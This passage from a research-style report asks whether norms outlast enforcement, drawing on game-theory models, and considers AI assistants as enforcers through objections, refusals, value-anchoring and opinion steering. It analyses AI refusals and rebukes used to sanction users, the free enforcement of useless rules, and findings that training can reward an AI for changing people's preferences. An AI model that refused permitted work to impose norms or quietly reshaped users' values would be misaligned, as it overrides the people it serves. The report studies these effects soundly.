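A village might contain separate groups that marry only among themselves, which could hide the expected pattern. To check for this, Efferson and colleagues also tested how readily 2,260 adults associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one. In a separate survey, people in every community disagreed about whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices.

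Cutting and non-cutting families often live side by side in Gezira, so a simple coordination trap can't explain why cutting continues there. Efferson and colleagues suggest that some families may have private reasons, such as religious beliefs or ideas about femininity, and accept that marriage prospects matter to some. But in their basic model, they assume that all families have the same payoffs. If families differ enough in how much they value cutting for its own sake, a stable mix is possible even if they all care about marriage too. The results are therefore stronger evidence against coordination as the whole explanation than against it as one motive among several.

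Vogt warned in a University of Zurich summary that if private reasons matter most, a public pledge may attract only families already willing to stop female genital cutting. A custom can also give way to a milder version that then persists. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Somalia a less severe form of cutting has almost completely replaced the most severe one.

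### Guilt and the next generation

A norm can also outlast enforcement if people have internalized it. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, describes the view in sociology that people keep making sacrifices for their group because they absorbed its norms while growing up. Nobody has to punish them, so second-order free riding, where people leave the punishing to others, is not a problem. But the guilt they would feel about breaking the norm must still outweigh what they would gain.

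Newcomers can see for themselves why they should follow a convention, but someone has to teach them to feel guilty about breaking a norm. Gintis notes that biologists distinguish between learning from parents, from other prominent adults and from peers. A norm can fade even if most parents pass it on. In an invented example, everyone in the first generation feels guilty about breaking a norm, and in each later generation 90% of children whose parents feel this guilt acquire it too. If no other children do, the share of people who feel it falls to 59% after five generations and 35% after ten. If 30% of the other children learn it from teachers or friends, the share settles at 75%.

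*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) points out that genetically similar people in similar environments can behave very differently because they have learned different beliefs and values. This shows that culture strongly affects behavior, but not that values last without enforcement, since groups that teach a value usually also enforce it. Parents who teach a child not to lie, for example, also scold the child for lying. It is therefore hard to find a generation that has learned a norm but never seen it enforced.

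Two experiments described earlier offer indirect evidence. In the traffic-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, most people obeyed a rule they had just learned and never seen anyone enforce. They may have brought a general respect for rules from a world where people enforce them. But the ratings collected by Abbink and colleagues suggested that when a norm goes unenforced, newcomers may learn that others don't care much about it. General respect for rules probably lasts longer than guilt about breaking a particular rule.

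### Copying the majority

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) model people who tend to copy whoever is doing best, as Axelrod's players do. These people also tend to copy whatever most people do, which Henrich and Boyd call conformist transmission.

In the model, people interact in groups of N. They first decide whether to give up C of their own payoff to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. Those who mean to cooperate fail by mistake with a small probability e. In the next stage, people can punish anyone who did not cooperate, and in each later stage they can punish anyone who failed to punish in the stage before. Each act of punishment reduces the punisher's payoff by φ and the target's by ρ. People learn separately how to behave in each stage, so someone can cooperate but never punish.

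If p is the share of people who cooperate, it changes in each round of copying by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)d + α(2p − 1)]

Here α is the weight that people give to copying the majority, and d is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, divided by the largest possible difference so it lies between −1 and 1. Without punishment, d is −1. When nearly everyone cooperates, 2p − 1 is close to 1 and the bracket is roughly 2α − 1, so cooperation lasts only if α is above one-half. Henrich and Boyd consider such a high α implausible because people who conformed so strongly would never take up useful new practices.

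Punishment needs much less conformity. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers lose little, as in the model by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, because they have only mistakes to punish. There is even less reason to punish people for failing to punish, because two people must first make a mistake. The minimum α that keeps punishment going in the last stage, stage i, is approximately

(eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i − 1)

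One example is a group of 20 in which 1% of people make a mistake at each stage, with Axelrod's penalties of 2 points for the punisher and 9 for the target.

| Behavior that conformity has to sustain | Minimum weight on copying the majority |
|---|---|
| Cooperating when nobody punishes | 50% |
| Punishing people who do not cooperate | about 0.2% |
| Punishing people who do not punish | about 0.04% |

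If a group averages fewer than one mistake per stage, each extra stage lowers the minimum strength of conformity needed to sustain punishment. Conformity of any strength can therefore sustain punishment at some stage. Punishment at that stage then makes it worthwhile to punish at the stage before, and so on back to the first stage, where punishment makes it worthwhile to cooperate.

If C, the amount a person saves by defecting, is very large, defecting may still be the better choice even when the whole group punishes it. Conformity can then sustain cooperation if it is strong enough. If the expected punishment is 80% of C, the minimum strength of conformity, α, is about 17%. Henrich and Boyd suggest that conformity may help explain why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify, although guilt could explain it too.

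The 50% in the table partly reflects how the model measures payoffs. Without punishment, the payoff lost by cooperating is the largest payoff difference possible, so d is −1 even if that loss is trivial. Henrich and Boyd accept that conformity alone can sustain cooperation when the loss is small.

Conformity may also solve a problem in Axelrod's game, where willingness to punish drifted at random when nobody defected. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people copy the majority's willingness to punish even when they have no occasion to use it. Henrich and Boyd show that a group where most people are willing to punish returns to that state after a small disturbance, but not how long the state would survive repeated random shocks.

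In this model, people rarely punish but remain ready to do so. If they lost that readiness, they would again gain by defecting. Conformity would also make recovery harder, because a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is stable too. A norm may therefore survive a short break in enforcement, but not one long enough for most people to become unwilling to punish.

### Which AI-shaped values would last

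AI systems may influence many values through praise, criticism, refusals and framing. Whether a value lasts after that influence stops depends on what people gain by abandoning it and what else keeps them from doing so.

| Value | Gain from abandoning it | Main support without sanctions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and some etiquette | Small | Coordination | Persists |
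| Honesty in private | Varies | Guilt | Persists when temptation is small |
| Costly giving | Large and repeated | Guilt | Usually decays |
| Attitudes that cost nothing to hold | None | Conformity, if any | May drift |

Suppose an AI assistant popularizes a new word for a common office problem. Colleagues who use the word with each other have a reason to keep it even if a later version of the assistant never uses it. If people use the word only in requests to the assistant, it will probably disappear once the assistant no longer recognizes it.

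Only some etiquette lasts because people need to match what others do. Two people who meet need to know whether to shake hands or bow, but nobody needs to write thank-you notes just because others do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses the notes as an example of a convention that few people may still follow. Writing them takes effort, so unless people enjoy it or would feel guilty about stopping, the custom depends on sanctions.

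Honesty in private brings no coordination benefit, and nobody else is likely to notice dishonesty. Private honesty should last among people whose guilt about cheating would outweigh the temptation, as guilt did for many of the employees who returned wallets. Other people need sanctions to stay honest. An assistant's criticism could have a lasting effect only if it taught users to feel guilty, and children would still have to learn honesty from someone.

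Costly giving is the norm most likely to decay without punishment. A person who gives $50 a month and would pay $20 a month to avoid feeling guilty comes out $30 ahead each month by stopping. Friends' admiration may make up the difference, but it is a social sanction, so the giving would still depend on how others react.

Admiring people who give to charity costs no money, so there is no steady pressure to stop. But nothing favors admiration over indifference either. If people copy one another at random, the share who admire donors can rise or fall by chance. In a small group, either everyone or no one will eventually admire them. If 80% do at first, there is an 80% chance that everyone eventually will.

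Conformity would give such an attitude some protection. With d = 0 and α = 0.1 in Henrich and Boyd's equation, an attitude held by 80% of people gains about one percentage point per round. Suppose an assistant then persuades a net two percentage points of the population to abandon it each round. If the assistant stops after ten rounds, about 69% still hold the attitude, and conformity slowly restores it. After 23 rounds, just under half hold it, and from then on conformity spreads indifference even if the assistant stops.

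## The view that AI can enforce norms at almost no cost

Punishing people who break a norm usually has a downside for the punisher, so people tend to leave it to others. In long runs of Axelrod's game, even metanorms, which call for punishing those who don't punish norm-breakers, usually failed to prevent this.

An AI system could avoid second-order free riding altogether. A chatbot responds to every request anyway, and criticizing or refusing takes it no more effort than helping. It doesn't tire of objecting, and it has no friendship or safety to lose if a user resents it. Since it gives up nothing by reacting, nobody has to punish it for failing to react. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) argues that a human bystander who punishes an offender makes a sacrifice for no reward, while an AI bystander "does not bear the cost of punishment".

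An AI system would also avoid both processes that weakened punishment in Axelrod's game. The system changes only when its developer changes it, so it does not copy forgiving players who score better, and its readiness to react does not drift when nobody breaks the norm.

Someone still has to pay for enforcement, and human groups often do so in advance. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) describes an arrangement in which each supporter of punishment pays a fixed sum beforehand into a body that sanctions offenders. Anyone who hasn't paid is easy to identify, even when there are no offenders. Without such a body, until an offense occurs, people who would never punish look the same as those who would. An AI assistant is even easier to fund, because people pay for it to help with their work and that payment also covers enforcement.

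Warnakulasuriya et al. (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, treat the cost of punishing as a useful check on indiscriminate punishment. A system that reacts without that cost lacks this check, so its accuracy matters more. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of 10,000 requests break a norm, and a system reacts to 90% of those and mistakenly to 1% of the rest. It would then react to 90 requests that break the norm and 99 that don't.

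### The norms game with an automated observer

A variation on Axelrod's game, worked out by hand rather than simulated, illustrates what changes when enforcing a norm uses up no points. A player who defects still gains 3 points, and each of the other players still loses 1. A single automated observer replaces the 19 players who may or may not punish. It notices 90% of defections and reacts to every one it notices. The metanorm is no longer needed, since its only purpose was to make punishing worthwhile. A player now only has to compare the 3-point gain from defecting with the expected sanction.

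| Size of the sanction | Expected sanction | Net result of defecting | Does the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −5.1 | Yes |
| 0.5 points | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | +2.55 | No |

Free enforcement guarantees a supply of sanctions but doesn't make them stronger. Axelrod's punishers take 9 points from a defector, while a mild rebuke from a machine might take half a point. Better detection would hardly help the weak sanction, because a player who was caught every time would still gain 3 points and lose only 0.5 for each defection. With a 90% chance of detection, a sanction has to exceed about 3.3 points to make defection unprofitable. If players copy whoever is doing best, it has to exceed about 4.4, because each defection also takes a point from each of the other players.

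The observer could also make the players more dependent on it. While it deters nearly everyone, the players' own vengefulness can drift. When someone defects, players who join in the punishment lose 2 points, even though the observer is already punishing the defector. If the developer then switched the observer off, few players might still be willing to punish, and boldness would rise as it did in Axelrod's original game.

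### Free enforcement of useless and harmful rules

This calculation is the same whether or not the rule does any good. Boyd and Richerson showed that human punishment can also sustain rules that do no good, but people who want to uphold such a rule must find enough others willing to punish violations, whereas with an automated observer, an operator only has to write the rule down.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) defines norms in a way that fits this case well. A group has a scheme that labels every action as punishable or not, and a norm is whatever the scheme marks as punishable. Human groups have mostly relied on volunteers to punish, so their members must broadly agree on the labels and be willing to act on them. An AI system's list of forbidden requests is also such a scheme, but the system applies it whether or not anyone else agrees.

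Suppose a company's writing assistant objects whenever an employee begins an email with "Hi" instead of "Dear". If the objections annoy employees more than typing "Dear" does, "Dear" will become standard, even though nobody is better off. Such objections would also keep a once useful rule going after the reason for it had disappeared.

### Refusal as withheld help

An objection may not bother people much, but a refusal takes away something they want. People can also punish each other this way, without necessarily losing anything themselves. The public's threat to stop listening to Hamilton was a sanction of this kind.

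*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models how withholding help can support a norm. People live in groups of *n* and first decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by *C* and produces a benefit *B*, which the other members share. In each later round, one randomly chosen member needs help. Every other member can give up *a* to provide that person with help worth *b*, where *b* is larger than *a*. After each round, another follows with probability *w*, so a group has 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average.

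All members start in good standing. Those who don't contribute to the project lose it for life, and those who fail to help someone in good standing lose it until they next help a person in need. "Shunners" contribute to the project and then help only members in good standing. "Cooperators" contribute and help everybody, while "defectors" do neither. Shunners and cooperators sometimes fail to help by mistake, with probability e. When nearly everyone is a shunner, a defector does worse than the rest if

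[(n − 1)/n] × [(1 − e)/(1 − w)] × (b − a)(1 − we) > C

The left side is what a member can expect to gain from mutual aid over the life of the group, and C is what a defector saves by not contributing. One of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples has 100 members, a contribution of 5, help that gives the recipient 2 and takes 1 from the helper, mistakes 5% of the time, and 20 rounds on average. The left side is then about 17.9, well above the 5 saved by defecting, so defectors do worse. With only two rounds on average it would be about 1.8, and defectors would do better. The break-even point is an average of between five and six rounds.

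A shunner who refuses to help keeps the resources that helping would have used. Cooperators also help people in bad standing, so they do slightly worse than shunners, and nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others. This advantage depends on mistakes, which occasionally put members in bad standing and give shunners an excuse to withhold help. In models where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, mistakes make punishment decline instead. Each refusal leaves the group worse off, since the help would have benefited the recipient more than it took from the helper. Because B does not appear in the condition, shunning can uphold a project that wastes the group's resources as well as it can uphold a useful one.

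Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who accept help but don't give any. In Fowler's simplified version, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. This is less of a worry when the helper is an AI assistant, which doesn't benefit from withholding help.

Panchanathan and Boyd also found that a few shunners cannot introduce a new norm into a group whose members already help each other but don't care about the project. The other members see the shunners refusing to help people in good standing, so they stop helping the shunners. An AI assistant doesn't need help from its users, so it could start refusing people before anyone else did, though its developer might lose customers.

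### How AI assistants differ from the helpers in the model

Panchanathan and Boyd assume that all members know how everyone else has behaved, and call this essential because mutual aid based on reputation cannot evolve when information is poor. A chatbot usually knows little about users beyond what they tell it, and they can leave out anything that would count against them. It also generally refuses a request without shunning the person who made it. Someone who is refused help with a threatening letter can get a recipe from the chatbot a minute later, while a shunner would refuse that too. Suspending the user's account is closer to shunning, but the suspension does not normally apply at other companies.

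AI systems might help people agree on who is in good standing. When people judge each other privately, they often disagree, and a justified refusal to help can look selfish to those who don't know the reason. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models a population of people who judge each other this way and adds an artificial agent with a fixed strategy. Even limited interaction with the agent changes people's reputations enough that justified refusals can be widely recognized as justified, and cooperation rises. But an assistant's refusal in a private chat doesn't have this effect, because nobody else learns about it.

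The model also requires people to need help repeatedly. Many users do, since they turn to an assistant every day and would lose a good deal if it stopped helping them. But a refusal that covers only a single request takes away none of that future help.

Refusals are weaker still when users can get help elsewhere. In the model, help adds up, so each member who refuses takes another b away from the person in need. But help from AI assistants is mostly interchangeable, and one willing assistant is enough. Suppose some help is worth $20 to a user, and getting it from another assistant takes $1 worth of trouble. The user then loses only $1 from a refusal. If nine out of ten assistants refuse, finding the tenth might take $3 worth of trouble. The loss jumps to $20 only if all ten refuse, and even then a search engine or a friend may be able to help.

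Competition also brings back second-order free riding in another form. A refusal may be no burden to the assistant, but a developer whose assistant refuses can lose customers to one whose assistant does not. Every developer might want assistants to refuse offenders but prefer to leave the refusing to its rivals. A law or an industry agreement that binds all developers could then serve as a metanorm.

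### Whether AI help should depend on people's conduct

An assistant can turn offenders away, or it can help everyone and hope that people follow its example. Hintze and Adami (2024) compared the two approaches in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, which simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Players form groups of five, and each either puts $1 into a common pool or keeps it. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally. A contributor gets back r/5 of each dollar they put in, so they lose money by contributing unless r is at least 5, although everyone would be better off if all of them contributed whenever r is above 1.

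Hintze and Adami then replaced a share ρ of each player's four neighbors with AI agents. Agents that always contributed made the pool larger but did not make players any more likely to contribute, because a player who kept the dollar benefited from the agents' money just the same. When players could control the agents, they had them contribute and kept their own money. Only agents that copied the player they were grouped with made a difference. A player who contributes then brings in a further 4ρ dollars from the agents, so contributing pays if r(1 + 4ρ)/5 is at least 1. For k neighbors, the condition is

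r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

In a group of five, the multiplier has to be at least 5 without agents, 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbors are agents, about 1.7 if half are, and 1 if all are.

Conditional help clearly does more in this model, but somebody has to provide it. When all four neighbors are agents, one player's dollar brings in four more, and the simulation doesn't track whose money that is. Hintze and Adami also assume that the agents copy players perfectly. An agent that copies one person's selfishness leaves the whole group with less, including anyone who contributed.

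Agents that always contribute fail here partly because the simulated players learn only from each other, not from the agents. In the model by Booker and colleagues, people play a prisoner's dilemma with humans and AI agents and can copy either, so agents that cooperate with everybody serve as role models. These agents spread cooperation better than agents that cooperate only with cooperators when people pay little attention to payoffs in choosing whom to copy. When people mostly copy whoever earns more, the conditional agents do better. Booker and colleagues assume for simplicity that the conditional agents always recognize what a person intends to do.

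Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, found a similar pattern for refusals. In their model, 100 human proposers each offer a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The 100 human receivers may accept any offer or insist on half. When people nearly always copied whoever earned more, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect. AI receivers that refused low offers made both groups of humans fair, but it took about 58 of them, more than a third of all receivers. Refusing a low offer costs the receiver a tenth of the money, which gives human receivers a reason to start accepting low offers, whereas the AI receivers follow a fixed rule and keep refusing.

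But Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, modeled agents placed at random in a social network and found that an intermediate number promotes cooperation best.

Experiments with people support conditional help less than the models do. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. People's contributions did not differ significantly across the three bot strategies. But participants saw only the group's total and did not know the bot's strategy, so they could hardly tell that the matching bot's contributions depended on theirs. They also had little to gain by responding, because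 each token a player contributed returned 0.375 tokens to that player, and the matching bot's later contributions raised this only to about 0.5.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. When participants knew their partner was an AI agent, they cooperated about as much as people did with each other only if the agent was "fair", meaning that it balanced its own interest against the common one and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, which fits a suggestion in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) that people may expect an AI to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. The fair agents cannot have succeeded by threatening to withhold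 help later, since participants had a new partner in every round. Participants who played with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other participants, and across the experiment this expectation was the strongest predictor of whether people cooperated themselves.

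## The view that AI can hold values in place without punishing anyone

An AI assistant might also support a norm by influencing what people want. Suppose a woman once told her assistant that she tries to be honest even when nobody checks. Years later she asks for help with an insurance claim, and the assistant drafts a strictly accurate one because that fits its stored profile of her. She can change the draft without consequence, so the assistant has not imposed a sanction. But many drafts like this may keep her thinking of herself as honest.

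In the compliance condition, this kind of influence works mainly through guilt (g) rather than the expected sanction (p·s). The assistant keeps her values steady. Nobody has to punish anyone, so second-order free riding doesn't arise, and she doesn't have to care whether the assistant approves of her.

### A model of users and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled how such anchoring might work in a population of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. V is a user's current values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the values that would serve the user best under current conditions. In the simulations each is a list of 60 numbers, but the mechanism is the same with a single number.

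At each step, four forces act on V. Users explore at random, move toward the average of the people they know, move toward their assistant's estimate, and learn from experience which values serve them well. The assistant meanwhile updates its estimate. Without random exploration and social influence, the rules are

V(t + 1) = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M(t + 1) = M + λ(V − M)

α is the strength of the AI's influence, w is how fast users learn from their environment, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. By default, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, so each step moves a user a tenth of the way toward the assistant's estimate and a twentieth of the way toward E, while the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the user.

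Because M is a running average of the user's past values, the assistant pulls users toward values they held earlier. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people trust an assistant more, and are more influenced by it, if it acts consistently on their values. They cite experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's opinions, but they chose α themselves rather than estimating it from those experiments.

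### Slower adaptation and the trust trap

If conditions change steadily, so that E moves at a constant speed, users lag it by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With the default settings, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for people without an assistant. If α rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 120 steps.

The assistant's estimate trails the user by 1/λ, or 10 steps, however large α is. This leads to what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In their model, people use the assistant less when its estimate differs from their own values, but not when both lag behind changes in the world. With the default settings and a steady drift, users would rely on the assistant more than 99% of the time at any level of α, even though a higher α leaves them further behind. People keep using a sycophantic assistant even when its estimate is badly out of date, because it hides part of the difference between its estimate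 and their values.

The equations support only part of this account. How much people use the assistant affects how well they do, because the assistant acts for them on outdated values, but the amount of use doesn't change α, the strength of the AI's influence. A user who gave up the assistant would still be influenced just as much. Constant AI influence is therefore an assumption of the model, which doesn't show that trust sustains that influence.

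In one simulation, E jumped by 1.5 units and the run continued for 120 more steps. Users with α = 0.1 adapted quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants. These strongly influenced users were still adapting, but slowly. With the default values of λ and w, the equations imply that they would have about 37% of the distance left to cover when the run ended, and that the remainder would halve about every 89 steps. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped, but also prove that every disturbance in their basic model eventually dies out.

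The delay grows if E depends on what people value, for example because institutions follow public opinion. Suppose E moves toward the population's average values at the same rate as users learn. Without assistants, society then changes at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce, and with default assistants it changes at a third of that speed.

Tomašev and colleagues mostly treat this drag as a danger because they assume that values ought to move to E. They acknowledge that it could also protect people from harmful changes, such as an erosion of human rights. Anyone who wants a norm to outlast its enforcement would want this drag.

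### What the model implies for a value nobody enforces

Tomašev and colleagues do not apply their equations to enforcement. The derivation below is new to this report and ignores random exploration and social influence.

V = 1 means full commitment to a norm, such as honesty in private, and V = 0 means none. While people punish dishonesty, E is close to 1. When they stop, E drops to 0, because people now learn from experience that dishonesty benefits them. V and M both start at 1.

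Suppose first that the assistant keeps updating. V and M can come to rest only when they are equal, and the assistant then exerts no pull. Learning is the only force left, so V must end up at E. The commitment disappears completely, and the assistant affects only how long this takes. In the long run, V closes a fraction r of its distance from E at each step, where r is the smaller solution of

r² − (α + λ + w)r + λw = 0

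With w = 0.02, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, r is about 0.0038, and the commitment halves about every 184 steps. Without an assistant, r equals w, and the commitment halves about every 34 steps. The assistant slows the decline more than fivefold but does not stop it, because users keep pulling its estimate down with them.

An assistant that never updates has a lasting effect. Its estimate stays at M, and users settle where its pull balances what they learn from experience:

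V = (αM + wE)/(α + w)

With the same numbers, V settles at 0.2/0.22, or about 0.91. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, V halves every 34 steps, as it would have without one.

Real assistants probably fall between these cases, since developers often give them both fixed principles and information about each user. Tomašev and colleagues model such principles as an additional, constant pull on M. If this pull is as strong as λ and the principles favor full commitment, V settles at about 0.83.

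If users learn nothing from experience (w = 0), any value can persist. This could apply to attitudes people can hold without giving anything up, such as admiration for those who give to charity. But the assistant only partly restores such an attitude after a shock. If a campaign suddenly talks users out of it, V falls to 0 while M is still 1. The assistant then raises V while M falls toward V, and they meet at α/(α + λ), or 0.8. The assistant has undone 80% of the change and now treats the other 20% as part of what users value. If the campaign continues until M also reaches 0, the attitude does not return.

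| Assistant | Do users learn from experience? | Commitment in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Falls to 0, halving every 34 steps |
| Keeps updating | Yes | Falls to 0, eventually halving every 184 steps |
| Keeps updating, with an equal pull toward fixed principles | Yes | Settles at 0.83 |
| Never updates | Yes | Settles at 0.91 |
| Keeps updating | No | Stays at 1 unless something disturbs it |

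The parameter values are invented, and a step has no fixed length in days or years. But *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026), which models people writing with the help of a shared AI, also finds that an AI has a more lasting effect if it does not learn from its users. In the model, a fixed AI permanently pulls writers toward its own style. If developers keep retraining the AI on its users' writing, its original style stops mattering. When all users conform to the AI equally, it settles on a weighted average of the styles they would have preferred without it.

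Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied AI that edits people's social media posts. They found that language models shifted the opinions expressed in posts on contested topics, for instance toward gun control, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. They then modeled an AI with fixed leanings that acts as an "invisible neighbor" to everyone. Each edited post influences its readers, whose own posts the AI then edits in the same direction. In a simple version of the model, if people give their initial opinion 10% of the weight and each edit moves a post 10% of the way toward the AI's position, the eventual shift in average opinion is about 4.7 times the bias from a single round of edits. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the shift was up to 8.9 times the single-round bias.

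An AI with a fixed position can therefore hold people's opinions in place or move them without reacting to anyone's conduct. But it holds people to its own position, which may not be the norm they had before.

### Lock-in through double counting

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people never stop learning from experience. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between people and AI can make them so confident that new evidence hardly affects them.

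In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with what the AI reports. The AI pools people's estimates and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier estimates, and the AI makes the same mistake about people's estimates, which already reflect its earlier reports.

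Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and b the weight that each person gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence in the AI's report adds b units to each person's confidence, and the AI then counts a × b units for each of them. After one round trip, the original unit has become

(N − 1)ab

If this is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per step. Errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything that people learn later, and the whole group becomes certain of a false answer. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right one. With 100 people, a and b only have to be slightly above 0.1 for it to exceed 1.

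That low threshold depends on the AI treating 100 people's reports as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If it gave all the reports together no more weight than one person's, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust probably shrinks as groups grow.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents run on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that summarized all their opinions, and then revised their own. On every question, the agents converged near one end of the opinion scale, which ran from 0 to 1. On one question, the average moved from about the middle to about 0.9, so the feedback created a new consensus instead of preserving the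 old balance of views. The agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so they had little reason not to converge.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. If a feedback loop exists, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster when a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

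The results were mixed. On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data, but when the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, the decline after version changes was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and not on the main one (p = 0.07).

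Even a clear decline would not prove that people's values had converged. Someone may mention fewer moral or political topics because they now use the chatbot for routine work. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at some tasks. The data also do not show that the new versions had learned from these users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomized experiments.

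### Training on values that the AI has shaped

Developers face the same risk of double counting when they train an assistant on its users' judgments. Suppose users rate how wrong it is to keep the cash from a lost wallet, on a scale from 0 to 10. On their own they would say 3, but the current assistant rates it 8. If their answers are one-tenth their own view and nine-tenths the assistant's, they will say 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8, or 7.5. Developers who compare 7.5 with 8 may conclude that the assistant represents its users well, although 7.2 of those 7.5 points come from the assistant.

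Researchers call predictions that affect what they predict "performative". *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a system as performatively stable if it shapes the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight. Such a system can pass every test that compares it with current users. Training can even encourage this influence, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), because methods that treat people's preferences as fixed can implicitly reward an AI for changing them in ways people may not want.

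Repeated retraining can correct the error if users still have views of their own. In the wallet example, developers who retrain the assistant on the answer of 7.5 will next measure 7.05. After ten rounds the rating is about 4.7, and it eventually reaches 3. Hardt (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If part of people's answers doesn't depend on the AI, retraining can recover the direction of that part even when the AI's influence is much stronger, though developers may have to limit the scale of the system's predictions. If users only echo the assistant, the rating stays at 8 however often developers retrain it. Correction therefore depends on something outside the loop still affecting people, as it does in the Tomašev model when w is above zero.

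Hardt also shows that developers can work out users' own view before the ratings settle. The rating fell by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.45 in the next. The ratio of these changes, 0.9, is the weight of the assistant's influence, which implies that users' own view is 3. This works only if users' own views stay the same between rounds. If a norm is already decaying, developers cannot easily tell how much of the change is due to retraining.

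An AI may also exaggerate what it learns from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to judge whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, because relying on a small bias improves predictions when the data are noisy. New participants then saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. The share of sets they initially judged sadder rose from 49.9% before they saw any of its answers to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

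When people replaced the classifier, the same procedure did not amplify the bias. The experiment therefore shows how a small bias can grow when it passes from people to an AI and back. Participants made quick visual judgments with nothing at stake, and Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the newly biased answers. A moral conviction might resist such influence better, or it might shift more easily because no one can check it against a correct answer.

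### Keeping a value without acting on it

None of these models includes what people give up by acting on a value. In the Tomašev model, learning pulls users toward E in proportion to how far their values are from it, not to how much they would gain by changing. A norm that costs people $1 to follow and one that costs them $1,000 could therefore decay at the same speed.

This matters most for norms that depend on sanctions. In the office kitchen, avoiding guilt was worth only $3 to most people, while skipping the washing-up saved them effort worth $10. An assistant that anchors users to their past values can at best keep that guilt at $3, so people would still stop washing up once colleagues stopped reacting, even if their values had not changed. To prevent this, an assistant would have to make them feel guiltier than they ever did while the norm was in force.

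Anchoring can do more for people whose guilt was already strong enough. Suppose the colleague would pay $12 to avoid feeling guilty, and this guilt shrinks in proportion to V. With the numbers above, it drops below $10 after about 10 steps without an assistant and after about 32 steps with one that keeps updating. With an assistant that never updates, it levels off at about $10.90, and the colleague keeps washing up.

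When that colleague leaves, somebody has to take over the habit. Tomašev and colleagues keep the same users throughout their simulations and acknowledge that this leaves out how one generation replaces another. Someone who has never held a value has no past commitment for a personal assistant to preserve. Only an assistant with fixed principles would pull such a person toward the norm, and its developer would have chosen those principles.

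## The view that AI reactions are too weak to count as sanctions

Skeptics doubt that an AI assistant's reactions amount to sanctions, because a user can ignore its objections even if it objects to every norm violation. In the compliance condition, the assistant may bring p close to 1, but this achieves little if s is small, as with the automated observer in the norms game.

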